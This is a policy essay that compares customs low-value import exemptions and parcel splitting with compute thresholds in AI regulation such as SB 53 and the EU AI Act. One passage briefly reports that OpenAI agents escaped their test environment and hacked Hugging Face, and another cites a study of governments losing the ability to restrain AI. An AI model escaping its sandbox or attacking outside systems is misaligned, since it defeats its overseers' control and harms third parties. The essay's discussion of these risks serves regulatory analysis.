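The test also leaves out what importers spend, because the statute refers only to "expense and inconvenience to the Government". Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal estimate that ordinary entry would add $23.19 in fees to each parcel, including $20.97 for a customs broker, a firm that prepares the paperwork. The fees would equal about half the value of a $47 parcel and roughly five times the 10 percent duty on it. A test that counted everyone's costs would still favor the exemption unless brokers became much cheaper.

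The Council of the European Union gave a similar reason for abolishing Europe's exemption. Customs authorities now had electronic data on all imported goods, whatever their value, so an exemption meant to spare them work was "no longer justified". But the same regulation set the €3 flat duty because existing computer systems could not yet apply the ordinary tariff to so many parcels.

### How the American exemption ended

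In January 2025, the last month of the Biden administration, the customs agency proposed two changes that would have kept the exemption. One would have required more information about each parcel, and the other would have excluded goods subject to certain special tariffs, including the extra duties on Chinese goods. The agency later decided that neither went far enough.

President Trump suspended the exemption by executive order, first for goods from China and Hong Kong from May 2, 2025, and then for goods from all countries from August 29. On July 4, 2025, he signed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which repeals the exemption from July 2027.

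The executive orders relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president regulate foreign commerce during a declared emergency. On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the act does not authorize a president to impose tariffs. The ruling did not address the suspension of the exemption. That same day, Trump withdrew the tariffs imposed under the act but signed another order continuing the suspension.

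The ruling also reduced the revenue the exemption would have cost, because there were fewer duties to avoid. The customs agency defended its June 2026 rule by citing duties imposed under other trade laws, which the ruling did not affect.

That rule and a companion rule for mail gave the suspension a second legal basis, the old power to make exceptions. The agency said its suspension would continue even if a president withdrew the executive orders. It put the rule into effect without asking for public comment, partly because it feared sellers would rush parcels into the country before the change. But the exemption had already been unavailable for almost ten months.

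The Congressional Research Service reads the 1993 amendment as requiring the government to exempt goods worth up to the minimum figure, but the agency maintains that its authority over the exemption "is, and has always been, discretionary". If the research service is right, Congress had made the exemption compulsory, and the agency suspended nearly all of it by using a power to make exceptions. The repeal will settle the question for the future.

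### How the European exemption ended

Until July 1, 2021, imports into the EU worth up to €22 were exempt from value-added tax (VAT), the sales tax that European shops have to charge. The EU abolished this exemption first, to protect tax revenue and to stop foreign sellers from undercutting European ones. It kept the €150 exemption from customs duty, which the Council of the European Union later said had made "systematic abuse" possible.

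In March 2022 a group of experts advising the European Commission called the flow of small parcels "exponential and unmanageable" and recommended ending the duty exemption as well. The Commission proposed this in May 2023. When EU governments agreed in November 2025, they planned to keep the exemption until a central customs data system was ready, which they expected in 2028.

They soon decided they could not wait that long. The regulation adopted on February 11, 2026 brought the end of the exemption forward to July 1 of that year. South Africa had already abolished its exemption in July 2024, and Turkey had cut its limit from $164 to $33 the following month.

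### The case for keeping the exemption

The strongest evidence for defenders of the American exemption was that it covered a larger share of shipments to poorer neighborhoods. Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal compared neighborhoods using zip codes in the records of three global delivery companies, which together carried 36 percent of exempt American imports by value in 2021. Among direct shipments worth less than $5,000, 73 percent of those to the poorest zip codes were exempt, compared with 52 percent of those to the richest. Poorer neighborhoods also received a larger share of their exempt parcels from China, whose goods faced the highest tariffs.

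With the exemption, the average tariff on these direct shipments was 0.5 percent in the poorest zip codes and 1.5 percent in the richest. The economists calculated that without it, the rates would be 11.8 percent and 6.5 percent. Shoppers in the poorest zip codes, who had paid the lower rate, would then pay nearly twice the rate of those in the richest.

They put the total loss from abolition at $10.9 billion a year using the delivery companies' records and $13.0 billion using a sample from the customs agency, which showed more parcels from China. For both estimates, they allowed for shoppers changing what they buy and assumed that the government would return the new tariff revenue to consumers. The annual loss per person would be $44 in zip codes with median incomes below $40,000, $36 in those around $100,000 and $89 in the richest, though people in the poorest zip codes would lose a larger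 share of their income than those in the richest.

The estimated cost of abolition depends heavily on the $23.19 in fees. The economists based that figure on what carriers and brokers charged while the exemption still existed, but firms handling a billion more entries might find cheaper ways to file them. *Destroying De Minimis*, a report by the American Action Forum, a center-right research group, estimates that abolition would cost between $8 billion and $30 billion a year. Tariffs make up about $5.4 billion at both ends of that range, while fees vary from $2.4 billion to $24.7 billion. The tariffs are a cost to shoppers but not a loss to the country as a whole, because the government collects them as revenue.

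Defenders also argued that poor screening justified collecting better information about parcels but not taxing them. By 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service, 79 percent of exempt parcels entered through Entry Type 86 or another trial program that collected extra data. Some critics of the proposed reforms wanted the agency to improve the data it already received before demanding more. The American Action Forum added that officers made 99 percent of fentanyl seizures at the southwest border, so ending the exemption would probably do little to prevent overdoses. But seizures are an imperfect measure of where fentanyl enters, because officers were less likely to find it in parcels they had little information about and no time to open.

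The customs agency replied that it had already tried collecting better data. It received additional information on Entry Type 86 parcels, but estimated that these entries still contained 34.8 million violations in fiscal 2024, such as false values and wrong product codes. Customs had received 475 million of the entries by July of that year, so there was at most about one violation for every 13 entries. The agency also rejected excluding only some goods from the exemption, because sellers could evade the exclusion by misdescribing what they sent.

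In December 2025 the agency reported that seizures of unsafe or noncompliant low-cost goods had risen 82 percent since the exemption ended for China. It credited the more detailed information that importers now had to supply. But the increase supports the defenders' argument for better data at least as well as it supports abolition, because the government could have required the same information without charging duty.

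The agency's argument about revenue was stronger. Better data would not bring in the duty that the exemption waived, and checking the data would add to the cost of processing duty-free parcels. That is a serious objection, since the law was meant to save the government money. But it does not answer Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal, who estimate a net loss of more than $10 billion a year even after counting the new revenue as a gain to the public.

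## How volume and technical progress change what a compute threshold catches

As developers spend more on chips, more models cross a fixed compute threshold, and regulators have more of them to examine. Better training methods also let developers reach the same ability with less computation, so models below the threshold become more capable. Customs authorities had trouble mainly with the goods they exempted, which grew to billions of parcels. But an AI regulator could have too many models to examine above the threshold and still miss a dangerous one below it.

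### How many models are above the thresholds

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, keeps a list of models that it estimates used at least 10²⁵ FLOP. The list runs to about mid-2025 and has 33 entries, of which the earliest is OpenAI's GPT-4. Only two have estimates above 10²⁶: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10²⁶, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10²⁶, which Epoch AI labels speculative. The group believes another 22 models are below 10²⁵ but cannot rule out that they are above it.

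Many developers keep their training compute secret, so Epoch AI often had to infer it from test scores. For each test, it fitted a curve relating score to compute for models whose compute it knew, then used the curve to estimate the compute of other models. To check the method, it hid the known figure for one model at a time. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B had used 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but the method gave 1.5 × 10²⁵, which would have wrongly put the model above the European threshold.

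In two forecasts from spring 2025, the number of models above compute thresholds rises quickly. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, predict between 103 and 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10²⁶. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 10 notable models above 10²⁶ by 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. For 2027, its slowest scenario gives 10 models and its fastest gives 80.

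Epoch AI projected the compute of each year's largest training run from investment, chip prices and the length of the run. In its central scenario, that compute grows 4.6-fold a year. Epoch AI then assumed that the year's other models would be distributed below the largest one roughly as in the past, and counted how many exceeded 10²⁶ operations. The total number of notable models grows by only 18 percent a year in this scenario, but the number above 10²⁶ grows much faster because models across the whole distribution use more compute each year while the threshold stays fixed.

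The evidence from 2026 fits the forecasts for the 10²⁵ threshold better than those for 10²⁶. Bertuzzi's April report that tens of models would soon pass 10²⁵ FLOP is about what the forecasters expected. But on December 4, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Some of the models below that level had advanced the frontier of AI ability, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report by IT之家 on his statement. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, adds that McCandlish's figure includes training after pre-training.

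One company's models make the low end of Epoch AI's range more plausible, but they are not enough to settle the count. They also show a weakness in inferring compute from test scores. If newer models need less computation to reach the same score, a curve fitted to older models gives estimates that are too high. Epoch AI gave no compute estimate for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro for this reason.

A threshold that rises with the largest training run would keep the regulator's workload steady. Kumar and Manning calculate that a threshold at one-tenth of the largest run so far would catch 14 to 16 models a year through 2028. With Grok-3 as the largest run, the threshold would be 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and only six of the 25 models with numerical estimates on Epoch AI's list would exceed it. However, one company could change every other company's obligations by training a larger model. If it trained a model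 with 10²⁷ FLOP, the threshold would rise to 10²⁶ FLOP, and most of this year's Claude models would become exempt even though they were no safer than before.

### David Sacks's objection to 10²⁵

Anthropic's draft federal bill uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's. On October 17, 2026, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that the bill as written would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", though he said some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies. *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) quotes his post.

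On November 30, David Sacks said that leading models use roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). He argued that large companies could easily absorb the cost of complying, while start-ups would struggle.

The price of computation gives his prediction some support. An Nvidia H100 chip running at 40 percent of its top speed needs about 7 million hours to perform 10²⁵ FLOP. At an illustrative rent of $2 an hour, that comes to $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. The reported cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is consistent with this. Epoch AI estimates that the model used 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said it cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Cheaper chips will let more companies reach the threshold.

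McCandlish's statement, four days after Sacks gave his figure of 10²⁷ FLOP, suggests that the figure does not describe every frontier model. A frontier model trained with slightly less than 10²⁶ FLOP would have used about ten times the compute of the proposed threshold, but would fall below California's threshold. Sacks may still be right about the largest models, since McCandlish spoke only of most Claude models. A commenter on backslashN's post thought that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models could well have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

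When Anthropic supported SB 53, it called 10²⁶ a starting point. In June 2026 it began recommending 10²⁵ for large developers' models. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. That belief is hard to check while competitors keep their figures secret.

McCandlish also blamed reliance on 10²⁶ for a gap in the law's coverage. Earlier this year, AI agents from OpenAI escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Compute may not fully explain this, because SB 53 requires reports only of critical safety incidents, and the state may have judged the hack by its severity.

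Supporters of a lower threshold answer the point about start-ups with a separate test of company size. Amodei had faced a similar charge in August and replied that Anthropic tries to propose rules that favor smaller competitors, and that many of the rules it has backed exempt companies with low revenue or spending (Fortune, 2026). With such an exemption, a start-up could train a model above 10²⁵ and have few or no obligations. Sacks's objection is therefore much stronger against a threshold that applies to every developer than against one that applies only to large companies.

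Exempting small companies is risky because a small company may train a dangerous model. In *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose a catastrophic risk and require further legislation. The details of Anthropic's bill may change. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the company promised to revise the draft after safety advocates complained that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop.

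### Why models below the threshold improve

Algorithmic progress means that models need less computation to reach a given level of ability. It comes partly from better model designs and partly from better data, such as training text with duplicates removed. *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper from Cohere, lists many small models that outperform much larger ones. Cohere is an AI developer that could itself be subject to compute thresholds.

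One of its examples is Falcon 180B, which a research institute in Abu Dhabi released in September 2023. It has 180 billion parameters and its developers trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens, so the usual formula gives about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Seven months later Meta released Llama 3 8B, which performed better with about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly a fifth as much. Llama 3 8B had less than a twentieth of Falcon's parameters, but Meta trained it on about four times as much data, so compute fell by less than the parameter count did.

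Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, can give a small model some of a large one's ability with little additional compute. Developers can also use it to split a training effort in two. Small models can be capable enough to matter. Epoch AI believes that OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before answering, used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, but the smaller versions, o1-mini and o3-mini, probably used less.

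Developers also improve models through reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards good answers. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that this stage teaches models skills such as solving science problems and writing code. The scaling laws describe prediction error after pre-training, which does not reflect what this later stage adds. The computation it uses still counts toward a total such as California's, but a regulator can no longer use the scaling laws to estimate a model's ability.

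None of the thresholds count computation spent while people use a model, an omission that *Beyond Training* criticizes. Producing a token takes about two operations for each parameter in use, so a 1,000-token answer from a model that uses 100 billion parameters takes about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. If the model first writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning, the total is about a hundred times as large. The extra reasoning may let the model solve a problem it otherwise couldn't, but its training compute stays the same.

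Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, points out that if dangerous results require a great deal of computation during use, only the owners of large clusters may be able to produce them. Barnett is describing a system in which governments already monitor those clusters, but the United States has had no cluster threshold since President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110.

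The cost barrier is also falling quickly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a result that costs $1,000 today will cost about $6 in two years. Some costs have fallen even faster. Scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold drop. These are prices for using a model, so they don't directly measure how fast the computation needed for training is falling.

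### From 10²⁶ to 10²⁵

Suppose that the training compute needed for a given ability halves every N months. It has to fall tenfold to go from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP, and a tenfold fall takes log₂ 10, or about 3.32, halvings:

time = 3.32 × N months

If N is 12, the fall takes about 40 months. Barnett cites estimates of algorithmic progress that range from threefold to 60-fold a year, all faster than the rate implied by an N of 12. The table shows the waiting times for threefold, tenfold and 60-fold progress a year.

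| Yearly fall in compute needed | Halving time (N) | Time from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 7.6 months | 25 months |
| 10-fold | 3.6 months | 12 months |
| 60-fold | 2.0 months | 7 months |

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. At the slowest of these rates, a developer could use 10²⁵ FLOP by February 2028 to match a model that needed 10²⁶ FLOP when the law took effect. At the fastest, a developer could do so by the end of July 2026.

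The range is too wide for lawmakers to plan around. Progress also varies by skill, so a rate measured on a general test may be wrong for hacking or biology. Even at the slow rate of threefold a year, after three years a model trained with just under 10²⁶ operations is as capable as one that would originally have needed 27 times as much compute.

When lawmakers leave a compute threshold unchanged, technical progress means that it exempts more capable models each year. Inflation had the opposite effect on the old $1 duty-free limit, making it stricter while Congress left it unchanged.

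### One dangerous model or many small harms

The value limit capped the duty lost on each honestly declared parcel, so the American exemption became expensive only because there were so many parcels. But a single model below the threshold can make an AI exemption fail, for example by helping someone release a dangerous pathogen, even if every other exempt model is harmless.

The number of exempt models still matters, because each is another chance for something to go wrong. If each of n models has a probability p of causing a catastrophe, and the risks are independent, the probability of at least one catastrophe is

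1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1 in 10,000, the result is about 1 percent for 100 models and 9.5 percent for 1,000. These figures are illustrative, and real models share data and methods, so their risks are not independent. But n rises as the industry grows, and algorithmic progress raises p for models of a given size, so the two effects compound.

Copying makes a single mistake harder to correct. Barnett notes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and that the parameters of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk. Once a developer has published such a model, a government cannot realistically recall every copy, whereas a customs agency that missed some dutiable parcels could still collect duty on later ones.

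Some harms from small models add up, as the lost duty did. If criminals use cheap models to write scam messages and take $50 each from 10 million people, the victims lose $500 million. Similarly, a thousand copies of a model that can find software flaws will probably find more of them than a single copy would. But if a model knows too little biology to design a pathogen, a thousand copies of it may be no closer to designing one.

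Training compute is a poor measure of these cumulative harms, because they depend on how much people use the models and for what. The venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI start-ups and so has an interest in lighter rules for them, argues that governments should regulate harmful use instead of model size. This approach works fairly well for scams, where police can respond to the first cases and prevent later ones, but much worse for a pathogen, where the first case could be catastrophic.

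### Who can change the numbers

Heim and Koessler give algorithmic progress as a reason to lower a compute threshold. They say a regulator might raise it if experience showed that models just above it were safe, or if cheaper computation brought in many small developers who could not afford to comply. The reasons to lower it and the reasons to raise it can grow stronger at the same time, and a single number cannot address both.

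The EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to change the compute threshold without a new law. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the figure when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, for example because of better algorithms or more efficient hardware. It does so through a delegated act, a regulation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months, which either body can extend by another three. At the fastest rate in the table, the computation needed for a given ability would fall almost eightfold during a six-month wait. The threshold is still 10²⁵, so the Commission has not yet used this power to change it.

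Under SB 53, only California's legislature can change the 10²⁶ figure, and it has not done so. The state's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to update the law's definitions. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required a state agency to update the bill's definition of a covered model every year. An early draft of SB 53 would have let the attorney general redefine a "large developer" by regulation, according to a California State Assembly analysis, but the final law does not.

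Under the federal FRONTIER Act, officials could raise the threshold in response to Sacks's worry about start-ups, but only Congress could lower it if algorithmic progress made models below 10²⁶ dangerous.

California may extend its AI rules to more companies without setting a new compute threshold. On November 18, 2026, the state published recommendations that include baseline safety standards for all AI companies, independent testing and the power to order an emergency shutdown. The announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), does not mention the compute threshold. Standards for every company would cover capable models below the 10²⁶ threshold, but would also impose costs on the small developers it now exempts.

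## How imports were split and undervalued to stay under the limit

Under both the American and European rules, goods worth even slightly more than the limit lost the whole exemption. At a duty of 25 percent, an importer owed nothing on goods worth $800 but $200.25 on goods worth $801. If the duty had applied only to the value above $800, the importer would have owed 25 cents on the $801 goods.

The $801 goods also needed an ordinary entry, which Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal price at $23.19. A seller who paid both the duty and the fee would have had to charge about $1,098 to keep as much as from an $800 sale. Many sellers lowered their prices to avoid this jump in cost. Sellers could also split an order or declare a false value.

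### When splitting and undervaluing pay

Suppose an American orders two $800 cameras, and the duty is 25 percent. If the seller sends both in one $1,600 parcel, the duty and entry fee come to $423.19 ($400 plus $23.19). If the seller sends one camera on Monday and the other on Tuesday, each parcel is within the daily limit, so there is no duty or entry fee. After $30 of extra postage, splitting saves $393.19.

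For an order worth V sent in n parcels, splitting pays when

(n − 1) × s < t × V + f

where s is the postage for each extra parcel, t the rate of duty and f the entry fee. For the cameras, it pays as long as the second parcel costs less than $423.19 to send. At a duty of 2.1 percent, roughly the average for comparable goods from countries other than China, the duty and fee come to only $56.79, but splitting still pays with postage of $30.

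European buyers had less to gain by splitting orders because the limit was lower. *E-commerce Imports into Europe* (Basalisco, Wahl and Okholm, 2016) uses an average duty of 7.5 percent for dutiable parcels. At that rate, splitting a €300 order into two €150 parcels saves €22.50 plus any handling fees, and the second delivery charge could cancel most of that saving.

The American clause on separate lots barred a seller from splitting the camera order to avoid duty. The clause covered only a single order, so a buyer who placed two $800 orders on different days could lawfully get the same saving.

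A seller can't split a single $1,600 camera but can declare it at $800, which also saves $423.19 and adds no postage. If officers seize every camera they find undervalued and impose no other penalty, undervaluing saves money on average as long as they catch fewer than about 26 percent of such parcels (423.19 ÷ 1,600). Fines and closer checks on the seller's later parcels would lower that figure.

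A $50 shirt sent on its own was already exempt from American duty, so neither splitting nor undervaluing could reduce the duty on it. Estimates of cheating therefore have to concentrate on goods and orders worth more than the limit.

### Parcels just below $800

The clustering that Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal found below $800 was much stronger for Chinese goods, which faced the highest tariffs. In their comparison with other rich countries, there were 63 percent fewer Chinese parcels in the $100 above the limit than in the $100 below it. For parcels from all countries, the gap was 24 percent. A separate customs agency sample, covering every carrier for one week a year, shows gaps of 66 percent for China and 36 percent overall, but these figures don't include the comparison with other countries.

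The economists tested whether splitting caused the clustering by counting the items in each parcel. If people were dividing large orders, parcels just below $800 should hold noticeably fewer items than parcels just above, but after 2016 the parcels just above held only 3 percent more. About 76 percent of exempt parcels in the 2021 data held a single item. Splitting two-item orders could explain the clustering of single-item parcels only if each item cost close to $800, which the economists consider unlikely.

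This is good evidence that splitting did not cause most of the clustering, but it does not show how much splitting occurred elsewhere in the data. A $1,000 order of clothes sent as two $500 parcels, for example, would not add to the cluster near $800. The item counts also come from only two express carriers, and sellers using cheaper services may have behaved differently.

The clustering is also consistent with undervaluation. A $900 coat declared at $790 looks the same in the data as a coat that sold for $790. Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal give reasons to expect little lying: customs audits parcels, carriers reserve the right to inspect them, and insurance above $100 depends on the declared value. The insurance argument is fairly weak here, because the seller of the $900 coat gives up only $110 of cover. U.S. Customs and Border Protection, however, says that many of the parcels cleared from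 a cargo list were "likely undervalued", but gives no figure.

### The European figure of 65 percent

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Regulation amending Regulation (EEC) No 2658/87* (2023), which would abolish the €150 exemption, reported that about 65 percent of e-commerce consignments were undervalued. It cited a study by Basalisco and colleagues, but that study did not measure this share.

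The study tested delivery companies and was commissioned by one of them, UPS. Between November 2015 and April 2016, the researchers had 385 online purchases sent from Canada, China, India, Japan and the United States to seven EU countries. About half went by post and half by express carriers such as UPS. VAT was due on every parcel because each was worth more than €22, and duty was also due on the 183 worth more than €150.

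VAT was charged on 98 percent of the express parcels but only 35 percent of the postal ones, so 65 percent of the postal parcels escaped VAT. That 65 percent would include even a correctly declared €50 parcel if the post office delivered it without charging VAT. Duty was charged on 99 percent of dutiable express parcels and 47 percent of postal ones.

Some sellers in the test understated values, more often by post than by express. Basalisco and colleagues dropped those parcels from their main analysis, so the 65 percent excludes cases it is supposed to count. They included them in a separate statistical model, which suggests that understating values helped avoid duty. The odds that duty was charged were about 24 times lower for an understated parcel than for an otherwise similar one.

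The European Parliament's *Managing the influx of substandard goods from non-EU web shops* repeats the error, saying that approximately 65 percent of parcels are "deliberately undervalued". The European Commission's *EU Customs Reform*, a web page about the same reform package, correctly describes the result as postal carriers failing to collect VAT. The result is also out of date, because every parcel has needed a digital customs declaration since July 2021.

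The Council of the European Union's 2026 regulation refers to "systematic abuse" through undervaluing and artificial splitting but gives no figures. The wording closely follows the Commission's 2023 proposal, which cited the misread study and a report by the European Court of Auditors as support. The auditors found that customs computer systems could not stop ineligible goods from receiving the exemption. Sellers could therefore cheat easily, but the finding doesn't show how many did.

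### Split orders and cheap single purchases

Nobody has a good estimate of how much of the growth in parcels came from splitting, in either the United States or Europe. The available evidence suggests that most of the growth came from people buying cheap things a few at a time.

The average duty-exempt parcel entering the United States in 2024 had a declared value of $47, so an order would have needed at least 18 such parcels to exceed the $800 limit. The European Commission's *Goods bought online* puts the average item in low-value parcels at less than €9, so a buyer would need at least 17 such items to exceed the €150 limit. Sellers sometimes send one order in several parcels because the items are in different warehouses, which raises the number of parcels without avoiding any duty. False declarations could make these averages too low.

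Costa Rica's customs data are better because they identify each individual importer. *De Minimis as a Constraint on Retail Market Power* (Argente, Méndez and Van Patten, 2026) reports a median individual shipment of $30, although the country exempted goods worth up to $500 until May 2021. Nearly all individuals imported a given product only once, so few can have been stocking up in small lots. They could still have split an order for several different products into separate shipments.

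American shoppers may often have been unaware of the limit. According to Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal, eBay and Etsy warned customers at checkout that parcels above $800 might owe duty, but Shein and Temu did not. Deng and colleagues attribute less than a quarter of the growth to tariffs. That share would include any splitting to avoid the new tariffs, along with ordinary purchases that the tariffs diverted to the exempt route. But cheaper shipping also lowers the cost of splitting, so some splitting could be part of the rest of the growth.

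Even if splitting was rare, it may have accounted for a larger share of the lost duty than of the parcels. The two camera parcels avoid $400 in duty, as much as 34 parcels worth $47 each would avoid at the same rate.

### Why the ban on separate lots failed

To apply the American clause to the two cameras, an officer had to discover that both parcels belonged to one order and then find reason to believe that the seller had split it to avoid duty. The paperwork rarely contained enough information for even the first step. Cargo lists often left unclear who would receive a parcel, what it contained and who had caused it to cross the border. Even the details that the Congressional Research Service lists for an informal entry do not include an order number.

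The parcels could also arrive through different carriers. In 2023, express carriers brought in 19 percent of exempt parcels, the Postal Service 8 percent and other carriers 73 percent. Until 2018, only express carriers could file their cargo lists electronically, and the rest had to present them on paper. An officer looking at a camera that arrived on Tuesday might have had no practical way to find the one that arrived on Monday.

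Random inspection is worse at catching split orders than undervalued parcels. If officers open one parcel in 100, they have a 1 percent chance of opening a $1,600 parcel falsely declared at $800. They have a 1 in 10,000 chance of opening both halves of a split order, and either half alone looks like an honest $800 parcel. If officers could search records of every order, they would need to open only one half, because they could look up the other.

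Officers who connected the parcels still had to establish the seller's purpose in sending them separately. A seller could say that the second camera had been out of stock on Monday, which would be hard to disprove. The clause also only withheld the exemption, so a seller who lost the argument owed the duty that an honest seller would have paid from the start. Without a further penalty, sellers had little reason not to try splitting orders.

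The shipments that officers refused at O'Hare in 2017 were an easier case because the paperwork listed the owners. Officers could apply the daily limit by adding up the value of each owner's shipments, without asking why anyone had sent two on one day.

### Cash deposits under $10,000

American banks have long had to report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the Treasury. Customers who want to avoid a report can make several smaller deposits, a practice called structuring. Congress made structuring a crime in 1986, and it is a crime even if the customer earned the money legally.

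Suppose a customer deposits $18,000 in cash at one bank, $9,000 in the morning and $9,000 in the afternoon. Once the bank knows that both deposits come from the same person, it must add them together and file a report, whatever the customer's reasons. If the deposits are a day apart, the daily rule does not combine them, and prosecutors would have to prove that the customer meant to avoid a report. If the customer uses two banks on the same day, neither bank sees the full $18,000.

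Proving intent has been difficult here too. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a gambler who had paid a casino debt with cashier's checks, each for less than $10,000, bought at several banks. Prosecutors had not proved that he knew structuring was illegal. Congress removed that requirement later that year, but prosecutors must still prove that a customer was trying to avoid the report.

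Banks nonetheless have a large advantage over customs officers in detecting splitting. They know who owns each account and keep a record of every deposit, so a run of $9,000 deposits is easy to spot. They must also report suspicious patterns to the Treasury, even when every deposit is below the limit.

### Japanese companies under 500 million yen

When Japan introduced a 3 percent VAT in April 1989, it offered a simplified version to companies with annual sales of up to 500 million yen, then about $3.3 million. Under the standard version, a company owed 3 percent of its value added, meaning its sales minus its purchases of taxed goods and services. The simplified version assumed that value added was 20 percent of sales for most small companies, so they owed 0.6 percent of sales.

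A manufacturer with sales of 1 billion yen and value added of 35 percent, about the average for the sector, owed 10.5 million yen a year in tax. If it split into two companies with sales of 500 million yen each, they owed a total of 6 million yen, saving the owners 4.5 million yen a year, or about $30,000.

In *The response of firms to eligibility thresholds*, Onji (2006) looked for this kind of splitting in annual data on roughly 15,000 companies belonging to corporate groups. Between 1988 and 1990, the concentration of companies at the 500-million-yen line rose by 12.4 percent and fell between about 570 million and 990 million yen. Changes in the companies' age, industry and other characteristics explained almost none of the rise. Onji estimates that the tax influenced the founding of 11 to 13 percent of the new companies in these groups between July 1988 and March 1991.

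Splitting was common, but it accounted for only a small part of the revenue the government lost by favoring small businesses. Onji puts the loss from splitting in 1990 at 22 billion yen, or 3.4 percent of the total. The rest went to companies that benefited without splitting. Splitting may also have caused only a small share of the revenue lost through the American and European import exemptions, but nobody has made the equivalent calculation.

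Japan had a rule against splitting companies that applied regardless of intent. The tax office treated a new company as part of its parent if the parent had founded it with assets such as machinery and related parties closely held its shares. A parent could avoid the rule by contributing cash instead. Even a company covered by the rule was taxed separately in later years if it belonged to a different broad industry.

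One trucking group founded a subsidiary in November 1988, as the tax bill was passing the lower house. The new company had the same telephone number, address and legal representative as an existing subsidiary. The two had combined sales of 529 million yen, just over the threshold, but Onji concludes that the tax office probably taxed them separately.

### What makes an aggregation rule enforceable

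These cases suggest three conditions for enforcing an aggregation rule. The parts need a shared identifier, such as an order number or a customer's name. One authority has to see all the parts. Officials should be able to add them together without proving why someone divided them.

| Rule | Shared identifier | Who sees all the parts | Proof of purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| US daily import limit | Owner or buyer, if the papers name one | Customs, through separate carriers' filings | Not needed |
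| US ban on separate lots | The order, which the papers rarely identified | Customs, through separate carriers' filings | Needed |
| US same-day cash reporting | Bank customer | Each bank, for its own customers only | Not needed |
| US ban on structuring | Bank customer | Treasury, if banks report the pattern | Needed |
| Japan's rule on split companies | Company and its owners | Tax office | Not needed |

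A rule that ignores purpose also catches people who weren't trying to avoid it. The customer in Ohio whose coat and boots happened to arrive on the same day owed duty under the daily limit. Legislators may accept that when the result is a modest bill, but they would have more reason to hesitate if the result were a criminal conviction.

Japan's rule shows that meeting all three conditions may still not be enough. The tax office had the information and did not need to prove intent, but its test relied on details that companies could easily rearrange, such as whether a parent contributed machinery or cash. A test based on who controls each company is harder to avoid because the owners would have to give up control. California's SB 53 uses that test for affiliates' revenue. Its rule for adding up training compute doesn't depend on intent either, but regulators need records that connect a developer's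 later fine-tuning to the original model.

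## Splitting a model's training into stages

Developers train almost every large model in several steps, sometimes months apart, and one company may do the early steps and another the later ones. An order, by contrast, is split into two parcels only if someone sends it that way. Whether a model crosses a compute threshold depends on which steps the law includes when it adds up the compute.

### Which steps count

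Pre-training, the large first stage, counts under every compute threshold for models. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as good answers to common questions, and often takes little compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that one kind of fine-tuning took about 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP for Meta's Llama 3 405B, roughly 1 percent of the pre-training compute.

Reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that a program or another model scores highly, can take much more computation. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used about 20 percent of its R1 model's training computation after pre-training.

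Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer comparing a model with the 10²⁵ threshold should count all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The developer may leave out safety tests, failed experiments and the training of a separate model that scores answers. California's SB 53 counts fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications by the developer. New York's amended RAISE Act has a similar rule.

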